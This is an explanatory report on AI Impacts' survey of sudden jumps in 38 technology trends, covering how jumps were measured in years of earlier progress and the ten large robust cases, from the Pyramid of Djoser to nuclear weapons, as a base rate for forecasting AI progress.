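# Surveys of large, sudden jumps in technology trends: what they counted and the base rates they give

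## The question the surveys asked and how the main one was built

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined 38 trends in technology, from the height of buildings to the energy of particle accelerators. It found ten events that each clearly advanced at least one measure by more than a century's progress at its earlier rate.

The ten include the first nuclear weapons and the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. Another 53 events produced smaller or less clear jumps. The first version of the project's web page dates from 2015, but the totals come from April 2020, when the researchers finished a long expansion of the work.

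AI Impacts is a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence. According to Hsu's (2015) report for Discover magazine, *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley founded the group. Elon Musk provided some of its funding through a programme for which the Future of Life Institute chose the recipients.

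### Why anyone would count jumps

*The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) uses explosives to illustrate a large, sudden jump. The weight of explosive that could destroy one tree stump in the year 800 could destroy a little over three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, called such leaps historical exceptions but noted that some observers expected one in AI.

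They reasoned that a single insight might greatly improve a program, and that nobody has to build a factory before using a new algorithm. Intelligent behaviour might also depend on a few simple ingredients. Finally, AI systems able to write software might speed up their own development, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

Other people expected AI to improve along a smoother path. In *continuous takeoff is a bad name*, a post on an online forum, Paul Christiano represents the camp that expects continuous progress and Eliezer Yudkowsky represents the other. Both have long written about the risks of AI. In this debate, progress can be very fast and still count as "continuous", provided that slightly less rapid progress came first. The post argues that the word obscures what the two camps really disagree about.

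If AI improves gradually, forecasters can learn a good deal from how fast systems are getting better or how quickly automation is replacing workers. Grace pointed out that these indicators are much less informative if the decisive progress comes all at once. AI Impacts also considered an abrupt arrival more likely to surprise people and shift power on a large scale, in which case research effort would be better spent on warning and preparation than on extrapolating dates.

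The researchers therefore looked at how often progress had jumped in other technologies. They would use that frequency as a baseline for AI, and could then raise or lower it based on evidence specific to AI. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* follows this approach, starting from the judgement that large jumps are rare in technology generally and then considering arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, might be an exception. One argument is that humans are far more successful than other hominids although little evolutionary time separates them, so a small step near the human level may bring a very large gain.

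AI Impacts also asked whether anything predicts where jumps will occur. Progress might, for instance, be more abrupt in conceptual work, or in a field that has already seen a jump. If past jumps had occurred in the circumstances that people cite when they predict one for AI, that would be stronger evidence for such a jump than the frequency of past jumps alone.

### The terms, with bridges as the example

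A metric is a quantity by which people measure a technology. For bridges, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* uses the longest span, which is the distance between two neighboring supports. The researchers could have used total length, mass or carrying capacity, but they chose span partly because someone had suggested it to them as a case of abrupt progress. They also expected it to reflect technology more than wealth, since a builder with more money can easily add spans but can't so easily lengthen each one. Total length is also ambiguous, because it is not always clear where the road ends and the bridge begins.

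A trend is the history of one metric, such as the length of the longest bridge span. Each new record adds a data point with a date and a value. For example, the George Washington Bridge set the record in 1931 with a main span of 3,501 feet.

A jump, which AI Impacts calls a "discontinuity", is a data point at least ten years of progress ahead of the earlier trend. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the number that actually passed. Jumps of 10 to 100 years are moderate, and those of 100 years or more are large. The George Washington Bridge was a large jump, of 132 years. The Golden Gate Bridge, which took the record to 4,200 feet six years later, was a moderate jump of 19 years.

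Some trends are so irregular that almost any new point may land far from the trend line. A jump is robust if a researcher judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. The ten events in the headline finding are those that produced jumps both large and robust.

An event is the invention or achievement that caused a jump, and one event can cause jumps in several metrics. In 1919 two airmen made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in a modified bomber, which raised the record speed for carrying passengers over the ocean and the record for carrying a military payload. AI Impacts counts this as one event and two jumps. Across the project, 63 events produced 88 jumps.

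Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explained that the absolute number of events is more interesting than the absolute number of jumps, because anyone can define any number of similar metrics and a single invention will then produce a jump in each. The number of jumps is more informative as a fraction of the trends examined.

A base rate here is how often jumps occurred in past trends, used as a starting estimate for a new case before considering its details. It can be measured per trend, per year or per unit of progress, and these measures give very different numbers.

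### The search for cases

Grace's January 2015 post already mentioned a list of cases that included a couple of very large jumps and many unchecked candidates. The project page followed on 2 February. In August, Grace (2015) announced in *Introducing research bounties* that AI Impacts would pay members of the public for examples.

AI Impacts (2015) offered $50 to $500 for a good example of abrupt progress, and guessed that it would pay about $500 for one as good as nuclear weapons. Ideally the change would exceed twenty times normal annual progress and take less than a year. AI Impacts preferred broad metrics to narrow ones, such as the adoption of a whole category of software rather than one version of one program. Entrants only had to send a paragraph, with sources, in the form "A caused abrupt progress in metric B". When it made the offer, AI Impacts knew of two good examples, nuclear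 weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and one moderate one. The offer closed after 3 November 2016.

The bounty was one of several sources. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers gathered around ninety suggestions in all. Some came from replies to questions on Facebook and Quora, and others from private correspondence. The researchers also searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises and noted what the graphs were about. They found more candidates while working on earlier ones.

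A suggestion could be a trend, such as building heights, or a particular object, such as the Burj Khalifa, so the ninety suggestions do not correspond one to one with the 38 trends. The researchers often collected data on several related metrics in response to a single suggestion.

The researchers had not investigated, or had not finished investigating, about fifty of the suggestions. This was often for lack of data, although they sometimes went ahead with very little if they could assess at least one development. The selection is therefore biased in two ways. People suggested cases that looked abrupt, which makes jumps look more common than they are in technology at large, so AI Impacts treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound. AI Impacts also completed the cases for which it could find figures. The effect of this is harder to guess, since a poorly documented technology may or may not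 have progressed smoothly.

### Choosing what to measure

Once the researchers had picked an area, they still had to decide which quantity to follow. AI Impacts explains the difficulty with the cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton so that people can use the fibre. A better gin might be expected to show up in any of these:

- cotton ginned per minute in perfect laboratory conditions
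- cotton ginned per worker per day by real users
- the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton
- the number of workers injured in ginning
- how widespread gins are
- the value of cotton.

An invention may be a great advance on one metric in this list and only a small one on another. The descriptions in the list are also incomplete, because a researcher has to specify how each figure will be found. In practice, the metric is often something like the daily output that users reported, according to sources that someone could find online within a day. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, introduced in 1793, AI Impacts collected figures for pounds ginned per person per day and looked for evidence on the cost of ginning relative to the value of the cotton.

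The researchers had no formal procedure for choosing metrics. They favoured ones that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which clear data were easy to get. They often started work on a metric and then set it aside.

The researchers also left out metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons. Some are obscure quantities constructed around a jump already known to exist. Their example is the weekly delivery of seltzer to Grace's street from one grocery store, over the period when her household found out that this store was the cheapest. Other metrics are too far from anyone's concern, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. A third group repeats a known result. If explosive power per gram jumps, then explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to detonate the bomb will probably jump too, and counting both would inflate the total.

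These exclusions are sensible, but they rest on judgement, as does deciding when two metrics are too similar. AI Impacts' 38 trends include four similar ones for the height of structures. They differ in whether they count only buildings or all free-standing structures, and in whether they compare a new structure with everything ever built or only with what was still standing.

The researchers later sorted the metrics by how close each came to the purpose of the technology. A feature is a desirable quality that falls well short of the whole purpose, such as the size of a ship. A performance proxy, such as cotton ginned per person per day, roughly captures the purpose. A value proxy, such as the real price of books, also takes costs into account. Sixteen of the 38 metrics were features of products, and eight were technical features, such as the intensity of a light source. Six were performance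 proxies for products, and eight fell into rarer categories. Most of the evidence therefore concerns single qualities of a technology rather than its overall usefulness.

### From scattered cases to a published count

Several people worked on the cases between 2015 and 2019, and their methods varied. In 2019 AI Impacts tried to make the methods more consistent. It published its methodology page that June and many of the case studies the following winter. Grace announced the results on 13 April 2020. Her post gives 37 trends in its opening and 38 in its summary, and the project page gives 38. The project page lists Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo as primary authors.

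The more systematic approach led Grace to conclude that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". Many suggested jumps had turned out on inspection not to be jumps, and she had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed. The team then received better suggestions and came across jumps where it had not been looking for them. The new methods also picked up many departures from trend that people would miss by eye, though Grace was less sure how much these mattered.

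The totals appear not to have changed since. AI Impacts (2015) keeps a copy of the project page on its wiki, last updated on 8 March 2021, with the same ten events and 38 trends. Later changes concern individual cases. The researchers updated AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) in October 2022 without changing its main figures, and the wiki records another edit in August 2023. The wiki has also gained a page on the altitudes reached by manned craft, which is not among the 21 case studies in the 2020 summary.

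AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) still contains uncorrected errors. The researchers added a notice about them in January 2023, but thought the page's conclusion, that there was probably no jump, would survive. Grace had written in 2020 that she had corrected too many mistakes to believe that none were left. She thought one or two of the ten events might change under closer scrutiny, but would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

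## Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

The 38 trends are measured in feet, knots, kelvins and many other units. To compare jumps across them, AI Impacts expressed each jump as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

### The procedure

The researchers compared each new data point with the trend as it looked just before that point. They took five steps:

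1. Choose the earlier period. It ends at the data point before the new one, and it can start anywhere in the record before that. If a metric was flat until 1967 and then rose steeply, the period for a point in 1992 might start in 1967.
2. Choose a shape for the trend over that period. A linear trend grows by the same amount each year, and an exponential trend grows by the same percentage.
3. Calculate the average rate of progress between the first and last points of the period.
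4. Divide the new gain by that rate. The result is the gain in years of earlier progress.
5. Subtract the years that passed between the last point and the new one.

For a linear trend, the formula is:

jump = (new − last) / rate − years elapsed

In the project's example, a trend had been rising by 2 units a year, and the record of 600 units was set five years ago. A new development then reaches 800 units. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed since the record, so the jump is 95 years.

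For an exponential trend, the formula uses natural logarithms, written ln:

jump = ln(new / last) / growth rate − years elapsed

The growth rate here is ln(last / first) divided by the years between those two points. Logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition. A metric that doubles every ten years and suddenly rises eightfold has gone through three doublings at once, which is 30 years of progress before subtracting the time elapsed.

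The size of the jump depends heavily on whether the earlier trend is assumed to be exponential or linear. For a rising metric with the same first and last points, the exponential formula always gives the smaller jump, because an exponential curve keeps getting steeper and would have reached the new value sooner than a straight line.

In step 3, the researchers used only the first and last points, whereas many analysts would fit a line through all of them. They had already picked a period and a shape that seemed to suit the data, so they reasoned that the average over that period should be a reasonable guide to yearly progress. With this method, gaps in the middle of a record do little harm, but one odd value at either end of the period changes the whole rate.

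### A linear case: the George Washington Bridge

Before the George Washington Bridge opened in 1931, the longest bridge span was 1,850 feet, a record set in 1929. AI Impacts had to decide how much of the earlier history to use. Its data begin with a 105-foot span in 27 BC, and growth was very slow for most of the time since. The record grew by an average of 0.25 feet a year before 1826 and 35 feet a year afterwards, although there was no clear turning point. For the George Washington Bridge, AI Impacts started the period in 1826, when the Menai Suspension Bridge reached 577 feet.

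The calculation then runs as follows:

- Between 1826 and 1929 the record rose by 1,273 feet in 103 years, or about 12.4 feet a year.
- The new bridge had a span of 3,501 feet, which added 1,651 feet to the record.
- At the earlier rate, 1,651 feet would have taken about 134 years.
- Two years had passed since the last record, so the jump is 132 years.

Other choices of trend give very different answers. A linear trend starting in 27 BC averages only 0.9 feet a year, which would put the same bridge more than 1,800 years ahead. An exponential trend starting in 1826 would put it about 54 years ahead, a moderate jump rather than a large one.

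The researchers acknowledged that the history of bridge spans fits neither shape closely, and that the sizes of the jumps depend on the trend chosen. They tried a few different linear trends, and the George Washington Bridge was one of five bridges that counted as jumps under all of them. This is some evidence that there was a jump, but much weaker evidence that its size was 132 years.

Each new record also changes the rate used to measure the next one. The George Washington Bridge raised the average rate since 1826 from 12.4 to 27.8 feet a year. Six years later, the Golden Gate Bridge added 699 feet, which was a jump of 19 years at the new rate but would have been about 51 years at the old one.

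### An exponential case: nuclear weapons

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses the relative effectiveness factor, which is the mass of TNT that would produce the same explosion as one unit of mass of the explosive. For example, one kilogram of an explosive with a factor of 2 produces the same explosion as two kilograms of TNT.

The earlier period starts with gunpowder, which had a factor of about 0.5 in the year 800. It ends with hexanitrobenzene, a chemical explosive with a factor of 1.85 in 1942. The new point is Fat Man, one of the first nuclear bombs, with a factor of about 4,500 in 1945. The researchers treated the earlier progress as exponential:

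- Between 800 and 1942 the factor rose 3.7 times in 1,142 years. The growth rate is ln(3.7) / 1,142, or about 0.115% a year, which means a doubling roughly every 605 years.
- Fat Man's factor was about 2,432 times that of hexanitrobenzene, and ln(2,432) is about 7.8.
- Dividing 7.8 by the growth rate gives about 6,800 years, or a little over eleven doublings.
- Subtracting the three years that had passed makes almost no difference.

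A linear trend through the same points would rise by about 0.0012 a year. At that pace, explosives would have needed about 3.8 million years to reach a factor of 4,500. The two answers use the same data but differ by a factor of more than 500.

Both figures are far above the 100-year threshold for a large jump. AI Impacts also tried an exponential trend without the early gunpowder figure and still got more than 3,000 years. The bomb therefore counts as a large jump under any of these assumptions, but the exact number of years means little, and it would be unwise to conclude from it that nuclear weapons were about fifty times as abrupt as the George Washington Bridge.

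The researchers worked from an incomplete record that left out many improvements in explosives between 800 and 1942. Because they based the rate on two points, the omissions would affect the answer only if they suggested a different trend. The researchers thought this unlikely, since the early explosives they knew of all had factors of around 1 to 3. They did check that no explosive before Fat Man had a higher factor than hexanitrobenzene, because the calculation uses that last point directly. Their figure for the bomb is somewhat low because they divided its power by the weight of the whole device, while for conventional explosives they counted only the explosive material.

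### Choosing the trend

The formulas are simple, and most of the judgement is in choosing the trend. The researchers reassessed that choice at each data point, using only the data up to then, though they changed it only occasionally. They had no formal test of fit, but AI Impacts describes the rules they generally followed.

The researchers treated a trend as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and they did not usually look for a better fit. They tended to use a linear trend if the data did not bend upwards, and leaned towards an exponential one in ambiguous cases.

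Preferring an exponential trend makes the count more cautious, because it gives smaller jumps. Allowing only two trend shapes can have the opposite effect. If a metric has been growing faster than exponentially, as the size of British naval ships seems to have done, even the exponential formula will overstate how far ahead a new point is.

Progress sometimes speeds up and stays fast. The researchers generally waited for two jumps in a row before assuming this had happened, then compared the third point with the new, faster rate.

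AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* shows the effect clearly. One of its four trends follows the tallest free-standing structure still standing at each date. In this trend St Nikolai, a church completed in 1874, and Rouen Cathedral, completed in 1876, were both jumps of more than a century. AI Impacts then began a new trend from 1874. The Eiffel Tower, which reached 300 metres in 1889, was 54 years ahead of the average rate since 1874, which was 2.2 metres a year.

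Another trend tracks the record height of the tallest structure ever built. It omits the two churches because Lincoln Cathedral had already reached a greater height in 1311. The Washington Monument set the next record in 1884 and was a jump, but one jump was not enough to establish a new trend. The researchers therefore compared the Eiffel Tower with average progress since 10,000 BC, about 1.4 centimetres a year, and found that its 131-metre lead over the monument was a jump of about 9,400 years. The same lead was a jump of 54 years in the other trend.

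The size of a jump depends on the length of the period used to measure earlier progress. A longer period would have made the jump for bridges much bigger, but it shrinks the jumps in land speed records. When AI Impacts divided the history of those records into several linear trends, it found jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. It found no jump of more than ten years when it compared each record with linear progress across the whole history.

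Grace explained that the rate of progress in land speed had changed suddenly and greatly. However, the records came so close together that none was far from the average trend since the first record. She thought there was a case for giving more weight to the short trends because they were unusually well defined. Either the long-run average or the short trends can be a reasonable baseline, but a reader who sees only the final number of years can't tell which was used.

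### Which points count

A data point needs at least two earlier points before it can be a jump, since otherwise there is no earlier rate. The researchers also excluded points for two other reasons:

- they expected that earlier data were missing, so an apparent jump would mean little
- the value of the point itself was too ambiguous.

A point excluded for any of these reasons could still help to establish the trend for later ones.

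Sometimes the researchers had too little data to calculate the size of a jump but could still put a limit on it. For the Great Eastern, a giant steamship of 1858, they had no long record of the world's largest ships, but they did have one for the Royal Navy. The world's largest ship is always at least as large as the Navy's largest, and shortly before the Great Eastern, a naval ship was the largest in the world. The world trend therefore started at or above the naval trend and ended level with it, so it cannot have been steeper. The naval rate gives a jump of around 400 years, so the true figure is at least that large.

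When a metric first rises from zero, the formula gives a jump of infinitely many years, because there was no earlier progress. AI Impacts gives the example of the number of Xootr scooters in the world, which went from zero to one or more on the first day of production. AI Impacts called such beginnings common but uninteresting, and dealt with them separately instead of including them in the count.

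They also needed conventions for uncertain records. If they knew only that a value was between 10 and 12, they recorded 10. If they knew only that progress had taken place between 2010 and 2015, they dated it to 2015. A low figure for one record makes the next gain look bigger, so they sometimes noted that the true figure was probably higher when this would affect the next data point.

When the researchers had to collect the data themselves, they concentrated on the years just before a possible jump, because a missing record there could make steady progress look like a jump. Gaps between two known records of similar size mattered much less, because little progress could have happened between them.

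### Progress after a standstill

The last step of the calculation, subtracting the years elapsed, affects metrics that stop improving for a time. If a metric doesn't improve for a hundred years and then makes a hundred years' progress at once, the jump is zero, because the new point has only caught up with the earlier trend.

The Washington Monument was 9.3 metres taller than the previous tallest structure, Lincoln Cathedral, which had reached 160 metres in 1311. Average progress up to then had been about 1.4 centimetres a year, so the extra height represented 679 years of progress. But 573 years had passed since the cathedral set its record, which leaves a jump of 106 years. If the monument had been about a metre and a half shorter, it would not have been a jump.

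This rule excludes developments that only restore an old pace, so the size of a jump does not quite measure how surprising it was. People who had seen no progress in their lifetimes might well have been astonished by a sudden return to a trend from centuries earlier, but that return would not count as a jump under the formula.

### Small gains on slow trends

The size of a jump in years depends on the earlier rate of progress as much as on the gain, so a very small improvement can count as a very large jump if earlier progress was slow. The clearest example is Rouen Cathedral, which in 1876 became the tallest free-standing structure in existence. It was 151 metres tall, and the previous tallest, St Nikolai, was 147.3 metres. That difference of 3.7 metres is a jump of 307 years.

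The earlier period runs from a 5-metre structure in 10,000 BC to St Nikolai in 1874. The record height rose by an average of 1.2 centimetres a year over those 11,874 years. At that rate, the next rise of 3.7 metres would have taken about 309 years, but it took two.

The table compares Rouen with the other jumps in the same trend from 1569 onwards. AI Impacts gives the heights and the jumps, and the figures in between follow from the formula.

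| Structure | Year | Gain (m) | Earlier rate (m per year) | Gain in years of progress | Years elapsed | Jump (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauvais Cathedral | 1569 | 2 | 0.013 | 158 | 20 | 138 |
| St Nikolai | 1874 | 5 | 0.012 | 451 | 227 | 224 |
| Rouen Cathedral | 1876 | 4 | 0.012 | 309 | 2 | 307 |
| Eiffel Tower | 1889 | 131 | 2.2 | 59 | 5 | 54 |
| Empire State Building | 1931 | 62 | 3.1 | 20 | 1 | 19 |
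| Burj Khalifa | 2009 | 277 | 4.0 | 69 | 34 | 35 |

The three churches each added five metres or less to the record, yet all three count as large jumps. The Burj Khalifa added 277 metres, more than the other five combined, but counts as only a moderate jump. This is because by 2009 the record had been rising by about 4 metres a year since 1874, and 34 years had passed since the previous record.

The contrast is even greater in a fast exponential trend. One of the project's metrics is the group index of light, which measures how much a material slows light down. A 1999 experiment raised the record from about 3,000 to 17.6 million, an improvement of nearly 5,900 times. Because the metric had already been growing by about 24% a year since 1962, the jump was equivalent to only 37 years of earlier progress. Rouen Cathedral's 2.5% improvement on its predecessor was equivalent to eight times as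 many years.

The arithmetic behind these results is correct. The unit measures how far a new point departs from the past rate of progress, which forecasters who extrapolate need to know, but it doesn't measure how large or important an improvement is. The researchers also recorded other figures for each jump, including the ratio of the new value to the last one. That ratio is 1.03 for Rouen Cathedral, 1.89 for the George Washington Bridge and about 2,400 for the first nuclear weapons, an order that most people would find more natural.

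The calculation alone would therefore put Rouen Cathedral in the same class as the George Washington Bridge. Researchers judged only the bridge's jump to be robust, because there had been too little recent progress in heights before the cathedral to say what a normal next step would have been.

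## The ten events that clearly put a trend a century ahead

AI Impacts measured large jumps from 29 events, including Rouen Cathedral. Grace judged that ten of these events produced large jumps that were robust. The table lists the ten by date and gives the size of each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate.

| Event | Year | Metric | Previous record | New record | Jump (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
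| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | 13 m | 62.5 m | 8,510 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Cargo capacity of the largest ship | 3,853 tons | 22,990 tons | 416 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 14 knots | 455 knots | 2,083 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 455 knots | 35,381 knots | 1,329 |
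| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 17,000 m | 42,300 m | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic | 26 knots | 106 knots | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 1,850 ft | 3,501 ft | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power relative to the same mass of TNT | 1.85 | 4,500 | 6,802 |
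| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 288 knots | about 10,000 knots | 524 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 35 K | 93 K | 140 |

The ten events account for 14 jumps. The pyramid set records in three of the four height trends, the Great Eastern in two measures of ship size, and the flight in two measures of speed. The other seven events produced one large, robust jump each.

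The figures are the ones AI Impacts used in its calculations. Its published accounts differ from them in places, mostly by small amounts. For example, *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* gives 2,085 and 1,335 years for the two telegraphs, and Grace dates the missile to 1958 in her list of the ten but to August 1957 in her description of it.

The Paris Gun is a more serious case. Grace wrote that the previous altitude record was around one mile (1.6 kilometres), but the calculation of the 227-year jump uses 17 kilometres. One mile can't be right, because AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) includes a balloon that reached 7,280 metres in 1803.

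### Four unusually large constructions

The Pyramid of Djoser, which Grace described as the earliest colossal stone structure in Egypt, reached 62.5 metres, 1,350 years after the previous record of 13 metres. The height of the tallest known structure had risen from about 5 metres around 10,000 BC to 13 metres by 4000 BC, doubling roughly every 4,350 years. At that rate, the pyramid's gain of more than two doublings would have taken about 9,860 years.

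The pyramid was the first of five in a row to set a new height record, and within about a century they had raised it to 146.5 metres. Grace therefore saw the change in growth rate as more basic than the jump at its start. She didn't explain why the rate changed. The faster growth did not last, and nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramid until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later.

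The Great Eastern, designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel and John Scott Russell, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and could carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. AI Impacts compared it with the trend for British warships and found it 416 years ahead in cargo capacity and 407 years ahead in weight. Both figures depend heavily on the curve fitted to the warships.

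New technology partly explains the size of the Great Eastern, which was 692 feet long. Brunel and Russell gave it a double hull made entirely of iron, with watertight compartments. Wooden ships were already near their size limit, and two wooden frigates from the same year, each about 335 feet long, were strained by their own length.

Iron made such a ship possible, but it does not explain why anyone wanted one. AI Impacts attributes the jump to some combination of innovation and poor financial decisions. Brunel had intended the ship for the Far East, but there was never enough traffic on that route for it. Its owners put it on the Atlantic instead, where it could not compete with similar vessels. The first American voyage brought in $120,000, when the company had expected $700,000 and was paying $5,000 a day in interest. The owners sold the ship in 1864 after years of losses, and the buyers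 used it to lay telegraph cables. No one built a longer ship until 1899.

Grace was not sure why the George Washington Bridge, which connects New York City with New Jersey, outdid earlier bridges by so much. She suggested that a crossing there was unusually valuable, since in 2016 the bridge still carried more motor vehicles than any other in the world.

She also pointed to its design. Most long suspension bridges of the time had stiffening trusses along their sides, and their spans were about 60 times as long as the deck was thick. For the George Washington Bridge, the ratio was about 350. Its chief engineer, Othmar Ammann, relied on a then-unconfirmed theory that a longer deck needs less stiffness for its length because its weight counteracts movement. The American Society of Civil Engineers' page *George Washington Bridge* credits Ammann's more flexible design with saving nearly $10 million.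 The lower cost is a plausible reason for the longer span, but neither source shows that it was the main one.

The Paris Gun was a German artillery piece of the First World War that could hit Paris from 75 miles away. Its shells rose to 42.3 kilometres, 25 kilometres above the previous record, which was set four years earlier by "Max", a German naval gun of 1914. The altitude record had risen by an average of about 110 metres a year since the first hydrogen balloon flight in 1783, so the jump equalled around 231 years of progress.

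AI Impacts could easily have missed a similar gun from between 1900 and 1918, but it thought such a gun was unlikely to remove the jump entirely. Even if the whole gain since 1914 had come in equal yearly steps, each year would have brought more than fifty years of unexpected progress.

Grace had little idea why the gun outdid its predecessors by so much, but her best guess was that its purpose explained it. The gun had a small payload, and its barrel needed frequent replacement. It was accurate enough only for targets the size of a city, but that was enough for the German army, which wanted to frighten the people of Paris. Engineers may have been able to build such a gun for some time without having a reason to. If so, the altitude trend partly reflects what people wanted from guns and balloons, and a jump in it doesn't necessarily mean that technology advanced suddenly.

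The jump also depends on including shells in the trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) covers only heights that people reached, and there the only jump of more than ten years since 1800 was Yuri Gagarin's 1961 spaceflight, a jump of 23 years.

### The two telegraph cables

Ships carried all messages between Europe and North America until 1858, and the fastest took more than a week. AI Impacts calculated the average speed, in knots (nautical miles per hour), at which a 140-character message crossed the ocean. The record for ships was about 14 knots and had been rising by about 0.2 knots a year since 1841. The first cable raised the record to 455 knots. At the ships' rate of improvement, that gain would have taken over two thousand years.

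The cable worked badly. According to *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, Queen Victoria's 98-word message took 16 hours to send, or about six words an hour. President James Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10 hours. The signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them. One engineer tried to fix this by raising the voltage, which destroyed the insulation after only 400 messages. AI Impacts puts the cable's working life at six weeks.

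Grace estimated that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, as long as the sender had already written them down. The cable was therefore a huge advance for short messages but possibly no advance for long ones. The size of the jump depends on the message length chosen, and AI Impacts called its choice of 140 characters somewhat arbitrary.

The second cable entered service in 1866 and was about 78 times as fast as the first. A message that would have taken roughly four hours in 1858 now took a few minutes. AI Impacts compared this cable with the average rate of progress since 1841, which was about 26 knots a year instead of 0.2 because it included the first cable. Even at this higher rate, the second cable was more than 1,300 years ahead of the trend.

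The comparison leaves out the eight years in between, when no cable worked and messages went by ship again. This kind of trend tracks the best speed ever achieved, even if the means of achieving it no longer exists. For people in 1866, the time to send a message fell in practice from the length of a ship's crossing to minutes, a much larger change than the one AI Impacts measured.

The delay had more to do with money than engineering. The public had lost confidence after the first cable failed, and Cyrus West Field, the businessman behind the project, did not raise enough capital for another attempt until 1864. A year later the new cable broke after the crew had laid 1,062 miles of it, and the end sank. Field returned to England and formed a new company. The project made five attempts in nine years, and Field seems to have led them all and put in a good deal of his own money. Grace thought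 his persistence might have brought fast communication forward by years, but that it had little effect on the size of either jump.

The Great Eastern laid the second cable, so two of the ten events are directly connected. Grace looked for an explanation but found no convincing one. The prospect of laying cables could have helped fund such a large ship, but she had not heard that anyone intended this. The second cable also doesn't seem to have needed a ship of that size, since smaller ships had laid the first, although the second was about twice as heavy. She also wondered whether the period unusually favoured individuals with ambitious and commercially risky projects.

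To explain the jumps, AI Impacts points to the narrowness of the metric. Land telegraphs and the semaphore, a chain of towers within sight of one another, were already in use. Neither could carry a message across an ocean, so improving them did not affect the transatlantic record. AI Impacts had expected that excluding such technologies would make a jump more likely.

### Steady progress behind two sudden records

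Grace made a similar argument in more detail about the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile. In both cases, she argued, the technology had been improving steadily for years, but this progress didn't appear in the transatlantic record until the technology could cover the distance.

Before 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by passenger liner. Shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the liner with the highest average speed, and raised the record from 11 knots in 1841 to 26 knots in 1909. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, at an average of 106 knots. They were competing for a prize that the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, had suspended during the war. At their rate of improvement, 0.22 knots a year, liners would have taken another 351 years to reach that speed.

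Aeroplanes had not suddenly become fast in 1919. The Wright Flyer, the first powered aeroplane, had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, or 26 knots, in 1903. Grace calculated that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds, too little to count as a jump. Even that figure favours the Flyer, because it compares the aeroplane's top speed with a liner's average speed over a whole voyage.

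The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, but a non-stop transatlantic crossing required about 1,600 miles. Over the next sixteen years, aeroplanes improved in both range and speed, and their speed rose faster than that of ships. None of this appeared in the record for transatlantic speed, because no aeroplane could yet make the crossing. When one finally had the range, the record rose by all the accumulated gains in speed at once.

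A few weeks before Alcock and Brown's flight, another crew made the first Atlantic crossing by air, in several stages. The longest stage covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours, but the whole journey took over ten days, longer than a fast liner needed.

Airspeed records support this explanation. AI Impacts studied aircraft speed records over any distance from 1903 to 1976 and found only one jump of more than ten years, in 1956. If the 1919 flight had depended on a sudden advance in aircraft speed, that trend should show a jump around the same time.

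In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. Until then, the fastest way to get a weapon across the Atlantic was by piloted aircraft, and the record in AI Impacts' data was 288 knots, set by a Lockheed Constellation in 1945. The missile probably averaged about 10,000 knots. Grace estimated that the shortest time for delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

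Rockets had been improving for years by then. The German V-2 reached an altitude of 85 kilometres in 1942 and 174.6 kilometres in 1944, and later rockets went higher. AI Impacts found no surprising progress in rocket altitudes between the last of the V-2 records in 1946 and the R-7. But rockets that came down in the sea a few hundred kilometres from their launch sites did not count as a way of crossing the Atlantic.

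For the missile, there was also a physical reason why the first successful crossing had to be very fast. An aeroplane can in principle fly a long way slowly. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight and travels like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the greatest distance it can cover is:

range = v² / g

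Here v is the launch speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the launch angle is 45 degrees. The range grows with the square of the speed, so a missile launched twice as fast travels four times as far.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* uses this relation to check the size of the jump. The speed record for payloads had been rising by about 18 knots a year, so to stay less than a hundred years ahead of the trend, the first missile would have needed a horizontal speed below 2,314 knots. Such a missile would have launched at no more than 3,269 knots and landed within 300 kilometres. Grace estimated that the shortest Atlantic crossing needed a horizontal speed of about 7,000 knots, which would have been hundreds of years ahead of the trend.

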